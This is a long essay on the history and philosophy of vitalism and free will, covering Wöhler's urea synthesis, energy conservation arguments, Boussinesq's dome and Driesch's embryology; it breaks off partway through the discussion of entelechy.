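# Free will and the precedent of vitalism: whether scientific explanation will make free will an obsolete idea

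## What vitalism, reductionism and free will each claim

Vitalism is the view that living things differ from non-living ones by a force, principle or organisation that physics and chemistry cannot account for. Biologists gave it up during the twentieth century. Free will is, roughly, the control people have over their actions when what they do is up to them. Some scientists say that belief in free will is the same mistake as vitalism, and that it will be given up too as neuroscientists learn to explain decisions. The biologist Anthony Cashmore said this most directly, in 2010.

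The idea of a vital force now looks very implausible. In 1966 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told any vitalists in the audience that they believed what "only cranks will believe tomorrow". Normandin and Wolfe (2013), in *Vitalism and the scientific image*, call the remark rather arrogant and complain that people have used "vitalist" so loosely that it can cover almost anyone from Aristotle onwards. This also complicates the comparison with free will, a term that is at least as loose.

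### Two kinds of vitalism

Vitalism, as most people understand it, claims that a special agent, generally called a "vital force", is at work in living bodies and nowhere else. The German embryologist Hans Driesch called his version entelechy, a non-spatial factor that he believed directs the development of an embryo. *Vitalism* (Wolfe, 2022) describes entelechy as using the organism's physical and chemical forces without being one of them. The French philosopher Henri Bergson wrote in 1907 of an élan vital, an impetus that he believed drives evolution and brings indetermination into matter.

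Much historical vitalism was milder. The Montpellier physicians who first called themselves vitalists, in the late eighteenth century, thought that size, shape and motion were not enough to describe a living body, but they did not want to say that a soul governed it either. Wolfe argues that they characteristically explained life as a particular kind of organisation rather than as a special force added to matter, though at least one of them, Paul-Joseph Barthez, appealed to vital forces in one edition of a book and denied doing so in a later one. In 1755, Louis de La Caze described the body, without adding any extra substance, as a "circle of action" in which effects turn into causes and causes into effects, so that nobody can find where the process begins.

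A vitalist of this second kind claims only that nobody can explain the organisation of a living thing from its parts. This is modest and probably true if "from its parts" means from the parts taken one at a time. The claim is much stronger if the explanation can also draw on all the interactions between the parts, and Wolfe does not think the Montpellier physicians made this stronger claim, since their vitalism was compatible with reduction.

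Mechanistic explanation, the usual rival to vital force, accounts for what a system does by its parts, their activities and their arrangement. A mechanistic explanation of the heartbeat describes muscle cells that contract, valves that open one way, and the order in which the chambers fill. Modest organisational vitalists have little reason to object, since the definition includes arrangement, but believers in a vital force have strong reason to, because a complete explanation of this kind accounts for what the system does without the force.

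Similarly, one person who believes in free will may think that a free choice needs a kind of cause beyond what goes on in the brain. Another may think only that a whole person, rather than any single neuron, does the choosing. Evidence against such a cause need not count against the second view.

### Reduction and elimination

Suppose a mechanistic explanation succeeds. It may still be unclear what has become of the thing that people set out to explain.

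Reduction here means explaining a thing by lower-level facts while still counting it as real. The standard example is temperature. Physicists relate the absolute temperature *T* of a gas to the mean kinetic energy *ū* of its molecules by the equation *ū* = (3/2)*kT*, where *k* is a constant. Nobody concluded from this that temperature isn't real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, people who reduce a thing generally consider it real: if thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too.

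However, Kuipers (2022), in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, points out that the equation by itself would equally allow a "reduction" in the other direction, and that some critics want a reduction to rest on an identity. For them, it must show that temperature *is* something molecular, as well as that the two quantities go together. Similarly, a neuroscientist who finds brain activity that reliably accompanies a decision has found a correlation, and needs a further argument to show that the activity is the decision.

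In other cases, people conclude from a better theory that a supposed thing does not exist, which is called elimination. Chemists once held that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier proposed that it absorbs oxygen instead. Nothing in the new chemistry corresponded to phlogiston, so chemists concluded that it did not exist.

Writers who want to get rid of something often compare it to phlogiston, and Ludwig (2013), in *Hysteria, race, and phlogiston*, sets out what the comparison usually assumes:

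- An elaborate theory posits the thing and appears to explain something by it.
- A rival theory has no place for the thing, even under another name.
- The rival has better support.
- The thing therefore does not exist, and the word for it refers to nothing.

Entelechy meets these conditions fairly well. With free will, nearly all of the argument is over the second condition. Everyone can agree that neuroscientists will some day explain decisions much better than anyone can now, but people disagree about whether anything in that explanation will deserve to be called free will.

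Ludwig thinks the phlogiston model is too simple, and the example of hysteria shows why. Psychiatrists dropped the diagnosis during the twentieth century, but many of the symptoms persist under newer headings such as conversion disorder. The diagnosis disappeared partly because psychiatrists decided to classify patients differently. On this view, most eliminations fall somewhere between discovering that an assumption was false and choosing to use other concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the example of weeds. Weeds exist, and gardeners pull them up, but botanists have no use for the category. Free will could conceivably end up the same way, as a term that is useful in court and in everyday life but not in neuroscience.

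The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem denied that vitalism should be classed with phlogiston, because he saw it as more an attitude towards living things than a theory that experiments could refute. He may be right about the attitude, but his argument doesn't apply to entelechy, which Driesch introduced to explain how embryos develop.

Biologists gave up the idea of vital force but kept the idea of life. They still distinguish the living from the dead, and still argue about what life is. Free will could be abandoned like vital force or kept like life, so anyone who cites the precedent of vitalism as a reason to give up free will needs to show that free will resembles vital force.

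### Determinism and causal closure

Two claims about the physical world do most of the damage in these arguments, and it is easy to run them together.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. It differs from fatalism, on which certain things will happen whatever anybody does. It also differs from predictability. In a chaotic system tiny differences in the starting conditions grow into large ones, so a deterministic world can defeat any finite forecaster, and parts of a world that is not deterministic can be easy to forecast. (A scientist who can predict someone's choices fairly well has therefore not shown that determinism is true.)

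The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* has an example that shows why determinism bothers people. Ted sees that the football is starting, feels a bit thirsty, remembers other pleasant Saturdays, and goes to the fridge for a beer. These causes of his action look like good reasons for it. But if determinism is true, the state of the whole world in 1900 and the laws of nature together also entail that Ted gets the beer, and he had no control over that state or those laws.

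Causal closure is the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, or has its chances fixed by physical causes. The second clause allows for quantum mechanics, which on some interpretations leaves certain events undetermined. Suppose an atom's physical circumstances give it an even chance of decaying within the hour. Determinism is then false, because those circumstances don't determine whether the atom decays. Closure still holds, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) explains, it rules out non-physical causes, because such a cause would have to alter a chance that physical circumstances had already fixed.

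Determinism can also be true without closure. If non-physical vital and mental forces existed and obeyed strict laws, the future would be as fixed as Laplace thought it was, but those forces would move some of the matter in living bodies. Many educated people in the late nineteenth century believed the world was like this.

So neither closure nor determinism implies the other, and they raise problems for different ideas. Closure counts against entelechy. In 1925 the philosopher Moritz Schlick objected that if the physical conditions already contain the causes of development, there is no reason to insert a non-spatial intermediary among them. Closure alone does not settle whether Ted could have stayed on the sofa. Determinism does bear on that question, but it is compatible with any number of vital forces, provided they keep to their laws. Anyone who argues from the failure of vital force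 to the absence of free will therefore needs a further argument to connect the two.

### Three things people mean by free will

In philosophy, "free will" at its core means what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) calls "a significant kind of control over one's actions". *Free Will* gives two common accounts of this control. On one, an action is up to a person if they were able to do otherwise, and on the other, if they were its source. Many philosophers include both conditions, and they disagree about how to understand each.

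A second meaning concerns what people deserve. Suppose Ted knew that the beer was the last one and belonged to his flatmate. Telling Ted off might stop him doing it again, or clear the air between them. Both are reasons to blame him, but they concern the future. Basic desert, a term introduced by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, means deserving blame or praise just for having acted, apart from any good that the blame or praise does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a test for it, which is to imagine an all-knowing judge in the afterlife, where punishment can no longer deter or improve anyone, and ask whether it would ever be right for that judge to treat one person worse than another for what they did. Many philosophers define free will as the control a person would need to be responsible in this sense.

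When people decide to pick up a cup of coffee, to take an example from the John Templeton Foundation (2020), they may believe without reflection that the decision was up to them. Philosophers from Augustine onwards have offered this experience of choosing as evidence that the will is free. More recently they have begun to ask what the experience includes, and in particular whether it includes any impression that one's choice is undetermined.

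The feeling of choosing, control and basic desert can each occur without the others. People sometimes believe they initiated a movement that an experimenter produced, so they can have the feeling without the control. A person might also have plenty of control and still not deserve anything in the basic sense. An experiment that discredits people's feeling of choosing therefore doesn't necessarily discredit their control, so it matters which of the three a given result is about.

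### Three descriptions of one decision

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist would point out that Ted wanted a beer, that no one forced him, and that he acted on his own reasons. The state of the world in 1900 may well have led to this, but it did so through Ted's wants and thinking. Earlier compatibilists said that Ted could have stayed on the sofa, meaning that he would have stayed if he had chosen to. A well-known objection is that an agoraphobic might go outside if he chose to but be unable to choose it, and he does not seem free. Many compatibilists now ask instead whether the process behind a decision responds to reasons. Ted's does if a phone call with bad news would have kept him from the fridge, while the agoraphobic's fear does not respond to reasons in this way.

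Libertarianism, unrelated here to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. For a libertarian, Ted acted freely only if he could have stayed put with everything up to that moment exactly as it was, including his thirst and the state of his brain. It is not enough that he would have stayed if things had been different. The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane, in a passage that Information Philosopher reproduces, concedes that many kinds of freedom worth wanting are compatible with determinism. But he maintains that there is another kind that is not, which people have only if at least a few of their aims began with them and continue because of them.

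Libertarians disagree about how an undetermined decision comes about. Some say that Ted's reasons caused his decision without guaranteeing it. Others reply that nothing would then settle what Ted does. They appeal instead to agent causation, in which Ted as a whole person causes the decision, a kind of causation that can't be reduced to events in him causing it. This version of free will most resembles a vital force, since it credits the whole creature with a causal power that no list of the events inside it would include.

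Free will sceptics hold that nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame or praise. They agree that Ted wanted the beer, thought about it and took it, but argue that his wants, and his way of weighing them against his flatmate's, ultimately came from factors outside his control. Few sceptics today base this on determinism, as the older "hard determinists" did. They argue that chance would not help, because a decision that could have gone either way by luck is no more Ted's doing. On this view, the flatmate may still ask Ted what he was thinking and expect an apology and a replacement, but may not hold that Ted deserves to suffer for taking the beer.

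Compatibilists expect free will to be reduced, as temperature was, and not eliminated. Sceptics are eliminators, but most reject only the power that would ground basic desert and still accept that people deliberate and choose. Libertarians who rely on undetermined reasons can accept that Ted's causing his decision is nothing more than those reasons causing it. Libertarians who believe in agent causation cannot accept this, so they must hold that even a complete account of the events in Ted's brain would not fully explain why he got up.

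## Vital force, energy conservation and the will, 1828–1880

Jöns Jacob Berzelius, one of the most influential chemists of the early nineteenth century, believed in a vital force. In the 1837 edition of his textbook, he compared the living body to a factory in which chemical processes take place, and he maintained that the elements obey different laws in organic compounds than in minerals. He described the vital force as lying "entirely outside of the inorganic elements", unlike gravity and electrical polarity, which are properties of those elements.

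By then Berzelius's former student Friedrich Wöhler had made urea, a component of urine, in a laboratory. Many people have since taken this 1828 experiment as the one that refuted vitalism. Berzelius had known about it for nine years and had congratulated Wöhler on it.

### The synthesis of urea

Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, traces Wöhler's synthesis of urea and the story that chemists later told about it. In 1824 Wöhler treated cyanogen, a compound of carbon and nitrogen, with ammonia in water. He obtained oxalic acid, which occurs naturally in rhubarb, and white crystals that he could not identify. He got the same crystals whenever he tried to make a different compound, ammonium cyanate, whether he combined cyanic acid with ammonia or mixed silver cyanate with ammonium chloride. In 1828 he identified the crystals as urea.

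This surprised him because cyanic acid and ammonia should have produced a salt. Urea is not a salt, and it had none of the properties that chemists expected of cyanates, yet it had the same composition as ammonium cyanate. In modern notation, ammonium cyanate is NH₄OCN and urea is CO(NH₂)₂, so each has one carbon atom, one oxygen, two nitrogen and four hydrogen, arranged differently. Chemists soon called such compounds isomers, and Wöhler told Berzelius that he had been testing for something of the kind.

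He also saw that he had made an animal substance without an animal. He could make urea, he wrote, "without need of a kidney", and he asked Berzelius whether this counted as producing something organic from something inorganic. He was unsure because the preparation of cyanic acid and ammonia itself started from organic material. A follower of *Naturphilosophie*, the speculative German philosophy of nature that Wöhler disliked, could therefore say that something organic had survived in his ingredients. (Historians were still arguing about this in the 1940s and 1950s. Some pointed out that another chemist, Carl Wilhelm Scheele, had long before prepared both ingredients from mineral sources.)

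Berzelius replied with enthusiasm and found it odd that the character of the salt had disappeared so completely, but he did not answer Wöhler's question or mention vital force. He also did not mention urea in the twenty-six pages of his 1837 textbook that explain how organic chemistry differs from inorganic. The physiologist Johannes Müller accepted the synthesis but doubted that urea was a true organic compound. Justus Liebig, a leading chemist and a friend of Wöhler's, told the British Association in 1837 that the discovery helped to open a new era in science, but said very little about what it meant for the vital force.

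The story that Wöhler defeated vitalism by making urea came later. In the 1840s Hermann Kopp wrote in his history of chemistry that Wöhler had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic compounds, which supposedly needed a life force, and inorganic ones, which chemists could make. Kopp did not claim that Wöhler had refuted the life force itself. Hermann Kolbe, who had recently made acetic acid from inorganic materials, told a longer version in his 1854 textbook, writing that a natural "dividing wall" between the two kinds of compound had come down. Later writers embellished the story. In a popular history of 1931, Bernard Jaffe described Wöhler trying again and again to discredit the vital force until the miracle happened one afternoon. Ramberg found Wöhler and urea in thirty of thirty-three American textbooks from 1922 to 1996. He thinks Kopp and Kolbe probably heard the story from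 Wöhler or Liebig and believed it.

Even if chemists had immediately concluded from Wöhler's synthesis of urea that vitalism was false, the experiment would have supported only a small part of that conclusion. Historians have pointed out that scientists then distinguished organic substances, such as urea, from organised bodies, such as a dog. A vitalist could accept that chemists can make urea and still think that they will never make a kidney. Wöhler's result counts against the claim that only a vital force can produce an organic compound. But Ramberg remarks that vitalism had as many definitions as adherents, so no single experiment could have refuted it. This precedent therefore doesn't support the hope that one experiment on the brain will disprove free will.

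### The argument from conservation of energy

A more general argument came from physics, and it applied to the will as much as to the vital force. Hermann von Helmholtz trained as a physician, and his work in physiology led him to the law of conservation of energy, which he called the conservation of force. In an 1861 lecture on what the law implies for living things, he argued that an animal is comparable to a steam engine. The animal takes in food and oxygen, the engine takes in fuel and oxygen, and both produce heat and mechanical work.

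van Strien (2014), in *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics*, explains how Helmholtz turned this against vitalism. Physiologists had often supposed that a vital principle governs the body by suspending its physical forces and releasing them again. Suppose, for example, that a vital principle could suspend the weight of a person's arm while the arm rose and restore the weight at the top. Lifting a four-kilogram arm by half a metre normally takes about 20 joules. Now it would take nothing, and the arm would still give out 20 joules on the way down. By repeating this the person could do as much work as they liked without eating, and the body would be a perpetual motion machine.

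The trouble arises because the force varies by itself. Gravity ordinarily pulls on the arm just as hard on the way up as on the way down, so lifting the arm and letting it fall yields no net energy. A vital force would cause no trouble if it depended on physical conditions in the same regular way. Helmholtz therefore left room for special agents in living bodies, but only if their effects "must be ruled by necessity" and are always the same in the same conditions. He excluded "any arbitrary choice in the direction of their actions". A vital force that met these terms would be one more regular force like those physicists and chemists already study, and would lose most of what attracted vitalists to it.

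Helmholtz used the German word *Kraft* (force) sometimes for energy, sometimes for Newtonian force and sometimes for any natural agent. He did not strictly separate these meanings, which made it easier to pass from a law about energy to a conclusion about agents.

Emil du Bois-Reymond, another physiologist from Müller's laboratory, applied the law of energy conservation to the mind in a famous lecture of 1872. He assumed that changing anything in nature requires a force. To move matter, the mind would have to exert a force, which would change the amount of energy in the physical world. Since that amount is constant, he argued, the mind cannot intervene. In a physical process the mechanical cause "passes completely into the mechanical effect", so the mind can neither contribute to the process nor arise from it. Du Bois-Reymond concluded that mental processes accompany brain processes but lie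 outside causation, and that they are as unintelligible to science as a perpetual motion machine.

The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain took up one possible solution, which was to count mental energy as another form of energy, convertible into the rest. The mind could then move the body without changing the total amount of energy. However, it would do so under the laws of physics, so the solution did not help anyone who wanted a will independent of those laws.

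Helmholtz still affirmed free will. This seems to conflict with his lecture, where he had just ruled out any arbitrary choice in the living body, which includes the muscles. A compatibilist could accept both claims, but Helmholtz instead said that science could not comprehend free will. He is an early example of a scientist who rejected vital force and kept free will.

Physiologists at the time could not measure an animal's energy budget precisely enough to test the argument. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell admitted in 1879 that no experiment on living beings had yet accounted for every foot-pound of work. But he added that the law of energy conservation was so well supported elsewhere that a physiologist who found a considerable discrepancy would distrust the experiment. The case against vital force was thus largely an extrapolation from the rest of physics. The extrapolation was a good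 one and contributed to physicists' later acceptance of causal closure, but it did not convince everybody. In an 1870 address, the physiologist Ewald Hering attributed a newly hatched chick's ability to run about and peck accurately at grain to an "organic memory" inherited from its ancestors. According to Lydia Patton, in *Mechanism, Life and Mind in Modern Natural Philosophy*, edited by Wolfe, Pecere and Clericuzio (2022), he thought that vital forces throughout the body supported this memory.

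The reasoning also had a gap, because conservation fixes how much energy there is but by itself often does not fix where the energy goes or when. A ball rolling across a level table at a given speed has the same energy whichever way it is heading, and a stone on a ledge has the same energy to release whether it falls today or next year. Other laws of mechanics normally determine direction and timing, but du Bois-Reymond had based his argument on energy. Several physicists and mathematicians saw that a mind or a vital principle might steer motion or release stored energy while supplying almost none of its own.

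### Triggers, helms and railway switches

Maxwell made this reply in an 1862 letter, shortly after Helmholtz's lecture appeared in print. He wrote that food, not the soul, is "the direct moving force of the body". Gunpowder propels the bullet when a man pulls a trigger, and a railway pointsman who sends a train down another line does not push the train. In an 1873 essay on science and free will, Maxwell compared the soul to the steersman of a ship.

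These comparisons all depend on instability. Some systems have what Maxwell called singular points, where an extremely small push decides between very different outcomes. He thought that more advanced beings have more of these points. Influences too small for any finite being to take into account could then have results of the greatest importance, and no experiment could rule out such influences.

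Balfour Stewart, another Scottish physicist, spoke of "delicacy of construction". He and the astronomer Norman Lockyer wrote in 1868 that the slight effort of pulling a rifle's trigger might explode a magazine or even "win an empire". A rifle does nothing by itself but is unpredictable when combined with a sportsman, so Stewart inferred that the sportsman must be the truly delicate part. He thought that a human being, or any other animal, is a machine of practically infinite delicacy. He and Lockyer left open whether a vital principle operates the machine, though they plainly hoped that one does.

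The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot thought that the vital principle operates the body as a person operates a machine, and he used boats to explain how little effort this could take. A man in a canoe has to overcome wind and current with his own muscles. In a sailing boat he only has to set the sails, and the wind does most of the work. On a steamship he does still less. Cournot saw no theoretical limit to this reduction in effort, and he considered the body a better machine than any that people have built. The French engineer Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant pointed out that someone who opens the outlet of a reservoir can fertilise a district or devastate it with hardly any effort.

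A helm or a railway switch changes the direction of an existing motion, while a trigger or a sluice turns stored energy into motion. But in every case the operator has to do some work. A finger must overcome the resistance of the trigger, and a pointsman must pull his lever. If the operator is an immaterial soul, this work adds energy to the physical world from outside, and du Bois-Reymond's objection applies however small the amount. Stewart and Cournot suggested that nature might have reduced the amount to nothing in living bodies, but they could not explain how. Maxwell was prepared to accept a violation too small to detect. He had shown that the second law of thermodynamics, which concerns the increase of disorder, holds only on average, and he may have suspected that other laws were similar. But if the violation is undetectable, experiments can provide no evidence for or against the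 soul's influence.

These writers had different aims. Maxwell cared mostly about free will, while Stewart cared about life and about how God might act in the universe without breaking its laws. Cournot, the reverse of Helmholtz, was a vitalist who denied free will altogether. He thought that something always determines what a person does, whether physical circumstances, reason, superstition or past experience.

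The French philosopher Charles Renouvier nevertheless remarked in 1882 that vital force and free will raised the same question, since both require reconciling a mechanical order with actions on it from outside. He was right if free will means what it meant to Maxwell, the power of an immaterial mind to change what the body does. Compatibilists mean something else by free will, which requires no such outside action.

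This also helps to explain why the debate took place when it did. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the 1870s a "silly season in the philosophies of freedom and necessity" and thought that the concept of determinism must have been under strain. Pierre-Simon Laplace, however, had published his famous statement of determinism in 1814, and other French writers had said similar things decades earlier. Van Strien argues that the new development was the use of energy conservation to reduce physiology to physics. Cournot accepted that physiology could be deterministic as long as its laws did not reduce to the laws of physics.

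### Boussinesq's dome

Joseph Boussinesq, a mathematician at Lille who did important work on fluid flow, thought he could reduce the operator's effort to exactly zero. He set out his theory in a 256-page essay in 1878, which Bordoni (2014) describes in detail in *Unexpected Convergence between Science and Philosophy*.

In mechanics, the forces on a body determine its acceleration at each moment. Predicting the body's path requires solving an equation, and normally only one solution fits its present position and velocity. Boussinesq drew attention to cases in which more than one does. His mathematics is very general and hard to follow, but it covers a simple case that the philosopher of physics John Norton rediscovered in 2003.

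Imagine a perfectly smooth dome with a particle at rest exactly on the top. Let *r* be the distance that the particle has slid from the top, measured along the surface, and let *t* be the time. Norton chose the shape of the dome so that, in suitable units, the particle's acceleration away from the top equals the square root of its distance from the top:

*r″* = √*r*

One solution is that *r* = 0 for all time. The particle stays where it is, its acceleration is zero, and the square root of zero is also zero.

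There is another solution. Pick any time *T*. Let the particle stay on the top until *T*, and from then on let

*r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144

To check this, find the velocity and then the acceleration:

*r′* = (*t* − *T*)³/36

*r″* = (*t* − *T*)²/12

The square root of (*t* − *T*)⁴/144 is also (*t* − *T*)²/12, so the equation holds after *T*. It holds before *T* because the particle is at rest. The position, velocity and acceleration at *T* are all zero in both descriptions, so the two stretches of motion join smoothly.

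Since *T* can be any time, the particle may sit on the top for a second, for a century or for ever, and the equation holds in every case. The dome is the same all the way round, so the equation doesn't fix the direction of the slide either. Nothing pushes the particle off, whereas a pencil standing on its point falls because some slight disturbance tips it, and would otherwise stand there for ever.

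The shape of the dome is essential. Near the top of an ordinary rounded hill, the acceleration is proportional to *r* instead of √*r*, and a particle at rest on the top can only stay there. If someone rolls a particle up the ordinary hill with just enough speed to reach the top, it keeps slowing and never arrives. A particle rolled up Norton's dome in the same way reaches the top in a finite time and stops. From a distance of 1, the trip takes √12 units of time, or about 3.5. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so if a particle can come to rest on the top in a finite time, one that is at rest there can also leave.

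Boussinesq drew this distinction, separating "stopping points", which a body can reach in a finite time, from places that it only approaches for ever. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz had given a general condition in 1876. A single solution is guaranteed if the difference between the forces at any two places is never more than some fixed multiple of the distance between them. On Norton's dome the force is zero at the top and √*r* at distance *r* from it, so the difference in force divided by the distance is √*r*/*r*, or 1/√*r*. This grows without limit as *r* shrinks, so no fixed multiple is large enough.

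The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had noticed a similar case in 1806 and called it "a kind of paradox". He was sure that the motion of a body must be fully determined, so he looked for a reason to prefer one solution and decided that the particle stays put because it has no velocity and no force acts on it. Boussinesq objected that this treats force as a cause that must come before any motion. The equation gives only a velocity and an acceleration of zero at the top, and the particle that slides off also has both at time *T*.

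Boussinesq argued that something outside physics had to decide what the laws of mechanics left undecided, and he called it a directive principle. On the dome, it would decide when the particle leaves and which way it goes. It would exert no force, not even an infinitely small one, because the particle obeys the same equation whatever the principle does. Boussinesq believed that this happens in living bodies all the time, and he defined a living being as a system whose equations of motion have points where a directive principle has to intervene. In his view, the principle follows fixed laws of its own in growth and heredity, so the outcome is determinate, though not determined by physics alone. In a free act, the principle is the will, and nobody can predict what it will do.

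Boussinesq's theory brings vital force and free will closer together than any of the other theories does, because it explains both by one kind of agent acting at one kind of point. He still thought that vital force was deterministic and free will was not.

He offered the dome only as an illustration, since a real dome has friction and gives slightly under the particle's weight. His serious candidate for such a system in the brain was a pair of atoms. He believed that atoms repel each other at short distances, attract each other at longer ones, and repel each other again at still longer ones. He showed that, under certain laws of force, one atom could circle the other for an indefinite time and then leave its orbit at a moment that the equations do not fix. But the speeds and distances had to be exactly right, and he conceded that the chance of this happening by accident was infinitely small.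 He proposed that living things maintain these conditions and pass them on to their offspring. He thought this fitted the facts rather well, since species last for ages and experimenters had failed to produce life from dead matter.

Another French mathematician, Joseph Bertrand, reviewed the theory in 1878 and complained that Boussinesq was "fearlessly confident in the formulas". Whatever the mathematics allowed, Bertrand could not see how the soul could change what the body does without exerting some force. If it cannot, nothing determines what happens at the critical point. Bertrand asked what a particle would do if it arrived there and the directive principle did not act. He thought it obvious that something must determine the answer, so he concluded that the equations were slightly wrong.

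He thought it an idealisation to treat force as varying continuously. If force really comes in a rapid series of tiny impulses, the usual equations are still an excellent approximation, as a polygon with a hundred million sides is to a circle, but the extra solutions disappear. If time advances in small steps, and the particle's velocity changes at each step by √*r* times the length of the step, then a particle at rest on the top, where *r* is zero, gains no velocity at any step and stays there.

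Boussinesq replied in 1879 that there was no reason to believe in these discrepancies between the equations and nature. But he had relied on something similar himself. To explain how conditions with an infinitely small probability could occur in every organism, he had argued that there is no physical difference between quantities that are close enough together, so nearly exact conditions would do just as well as exact ones. If that holds for a singular point and a very unstable one, it also holds for zero force and a very small force, and the theory loses its one advantage over Maxwell's trigger. In a footnote, Boussinesq admitted that his theory and its rivals were empirically equivalent and said there was little reason to quarrel.

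Maxwell liked the theory but saw much the same drawback. He wrote to the scientist Francis Galton in 1879 that Boussinesq had reduced the will's work to "mathematical zero", but only by requiring certain constants to have exact values, which Maxwell expected to prove "very expensive".

The mathematics of the dome is still valid. It shows that determinism does not follow from Newton's equations alone, unless one rules out such domes as too idealised, as some philosophers do. But nobody has shown that a living body contains anything like the dome. A particle leaving the top at an undetermined moment is also not by itself a decision, and present-day appeals to indeterminism face the same difficulty. Most physicists and mathematicians never took much interest in Boussinesq's programme. Philosophers took over the debate, but according to Bordoni their interest had also faded by the late 1880s.

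### Kelvin and the seven riddles

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, helped found thermodynamics and knew the law of conservation of energy well. In 1852 he wrote that people know from consciousness that their bodies obey their will to some extent, and that animated creatures therefore appear able to apply forces directly to particles inside their bodies. This goes further than Maxwell's steersman, who hardly has to exert any force.

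Kelvin's best-known statement on the subject comes from "On the Dissipation of Energy", which he reprinted in 1894 in the second volume of his *Popular Lectures and Addresses*. He wrote that the influence of animal or vegetable life on matter is "infinitely beyond the range ...". His examples of life's power to direct moving particles were "the demonstrated daily miracle of our human free-will" and the growth of generation after generation of plants from a single seed. He thought both were infinitely different from anything a chance meeting of atoms could produce.

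Modern biologists would agree with Kelvin that a plant does not grow by chance, but they would add that it needs no outside guidance, because its growth is an orderly process that depends on the structure of its cells. Kelvin contrasts life with chance in his sentence and omits this possibility. He also omits the corresponding possibility for the will, that a decision might be an orderly process in a brain rather than a miracle or an accident.

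Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage in his essay *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* as an example of taking pride in a mystery. Kelvin published it more than sixty years after Wöhler synthesized urea, which happened when Kelvin was a small child. The essay reverses this order, calling the synthesis "later" and describing it as a major blow to vitalism. The actual order fits Ramberg's account that the experiment did little to discourage vitalists.

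Kelvin returned to the theme several times. In August 1871 The Spectator reported his view that life can only come from life, and mocked his suggestion that it might have reached the earth on a moss-covered meteorite. In a later speech he recalled asking Liebig, on a country walk, whether the grass and flowers around them grew by mere chemical force. Liebig answered that he could no more believe that than believe a botany book had grown that way. A newspaper report of the speech also quotes Kelvin as calling every free action "a miracle to physical, and chemical, and mathematical science". Today in Science History, which reproduces the report, could not find the original newspaper, so the 1894 text is better evidence for what he thought.

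Du Bois-Reymond, by contrast, did not expect the questions of life and the will to have the same outcome. In an 1880 lecture in Berlin, he listed seven "world riddles": the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, the origin of life, the apparently purposeful order of nature, the origin of simple sensations, the origin of rational thought and language, and free will. He also criticised Boussinesq in the lecture, arguing that a directive principle would still need some force, however small. Van Strien shows that this criticism misreads Boussinesq.

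Emil du Bois-Reymond thought science would never solve three of his seven "world riddles": the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and sensation. He did not include the origin of life among these because, given matter in motion, he regarded it as an extremely difficult problem in mechanics that scientists could in principle solve. He could not make up his mind about free will. He said that no riddle remains if people are willing to deny free will and call the feeling of freedom an illusion, but that if they insist freedom is real, science will never explain it, just as it will never explain sensation.

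## Driesch, Bergson and the élan vital, 1889–1914

Du Bois-Reymond regarded the origin of life as a hard problem in mechanics. In the 1880s the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux took much the same view of how an egg becomes an animal, and founded a research programme on that view, *Entwicklungsmechanik*, the mechanics of development. Hans Driesch joined the programme as a young man and came to believe the problem had no mechanical solution.

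### Half a frog and a whole sea urchin

Roux suspected that the differences between parts of the body already exist in the chromosomes of the fertilised egg. Each cell division would distribute them so that every cell received what it needed to make its own part.

In 1888 Roux tested this on frog eggs. He waited until an egg had divided into two cells and killed one of them with a hot needle. The other cell, with the dead one still attached, went on dividing and formed half an embryo. He concluded that the early embryo is a mosaic of parts that develop independently.

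Driesch tried something similar with sea urchins and published the result in 1892. He shook two-celled eggs hard until some of the pairs came apart, rather than killing one of the cells. At first a separated cell produced half an embryo, as Roux would have expected. By the next morning it had become a complete swimming larva, normal except that it was half the usual size. Driesch recalled in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, his lectures of 1907 and 1908, that things had turned out "as they were bound to do and not as I had expected".

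The two results do not strictly conflict, since Roux used frogs and Driesch used sea urchins, and Roux had left the dead cell in place. Roux suggested that sea urchin cells carry a reserve of hereditary material for use after injury. Driesch compared this theory to a pyramid standing on its point, with a hypothetical notion at the bottom, auxiliary hypotheses piled on it, and his own simple results as the heavy base on top.

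Driesch took seven years to move from this experiment to vitalism. Ghyslain Bolduc, in a chapter of Donohue and Wolfe's *Vitalism and Its Legacy in Twentieth Century Life Sciences and Philosophy* (2023), shows that Driesch at first expected a mechanical explanation of his result and tried to supply one. In 1894 he proposed that cells send one another chemical and mechanical signals, and that each responds according to its position relative to fixed points such as the embryo's poles. In 1895 he cut some older embryos in half across the middle. Each half had lost one of the poles, yet both healed, and in each the gut was smaller but kept the right proportions between front, middle and back. Driesch could not see how cells could manage this without their reference points. In 1899 he gave up the search for a mechanism and began to write of "vitalistic causality".

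### What entelechy was supposed to do

Driesch's argument depends on the fact that what a cell becomes varies with the whole it belongs to. In a hypothetical row of twelve cells that will form an animal, the first third becomes the front, the second the middle and the last the back, so cell 5 becomes part of the middle. If someone cuts off cells 7 to 12, the remaining six form a smaller animal, and cell 5, now in the last third, becomes part of the back. In a piece made of cells 5 to 10, it would become part of the front.

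Driesch wrote the fate of a cell X as

(X) = *f*[*l*, *s*, *E*]

where *l* is the cell's relative position, *s* is the size of the whole, and *E* is whatever ensures that the right thing happens for every position and size. He called a group of cells that behaves like this a harmonious-equipotential system. The cells are equipotential because any of them can become what any other can, and harmonious because they still produce a single well-proportioned animal.

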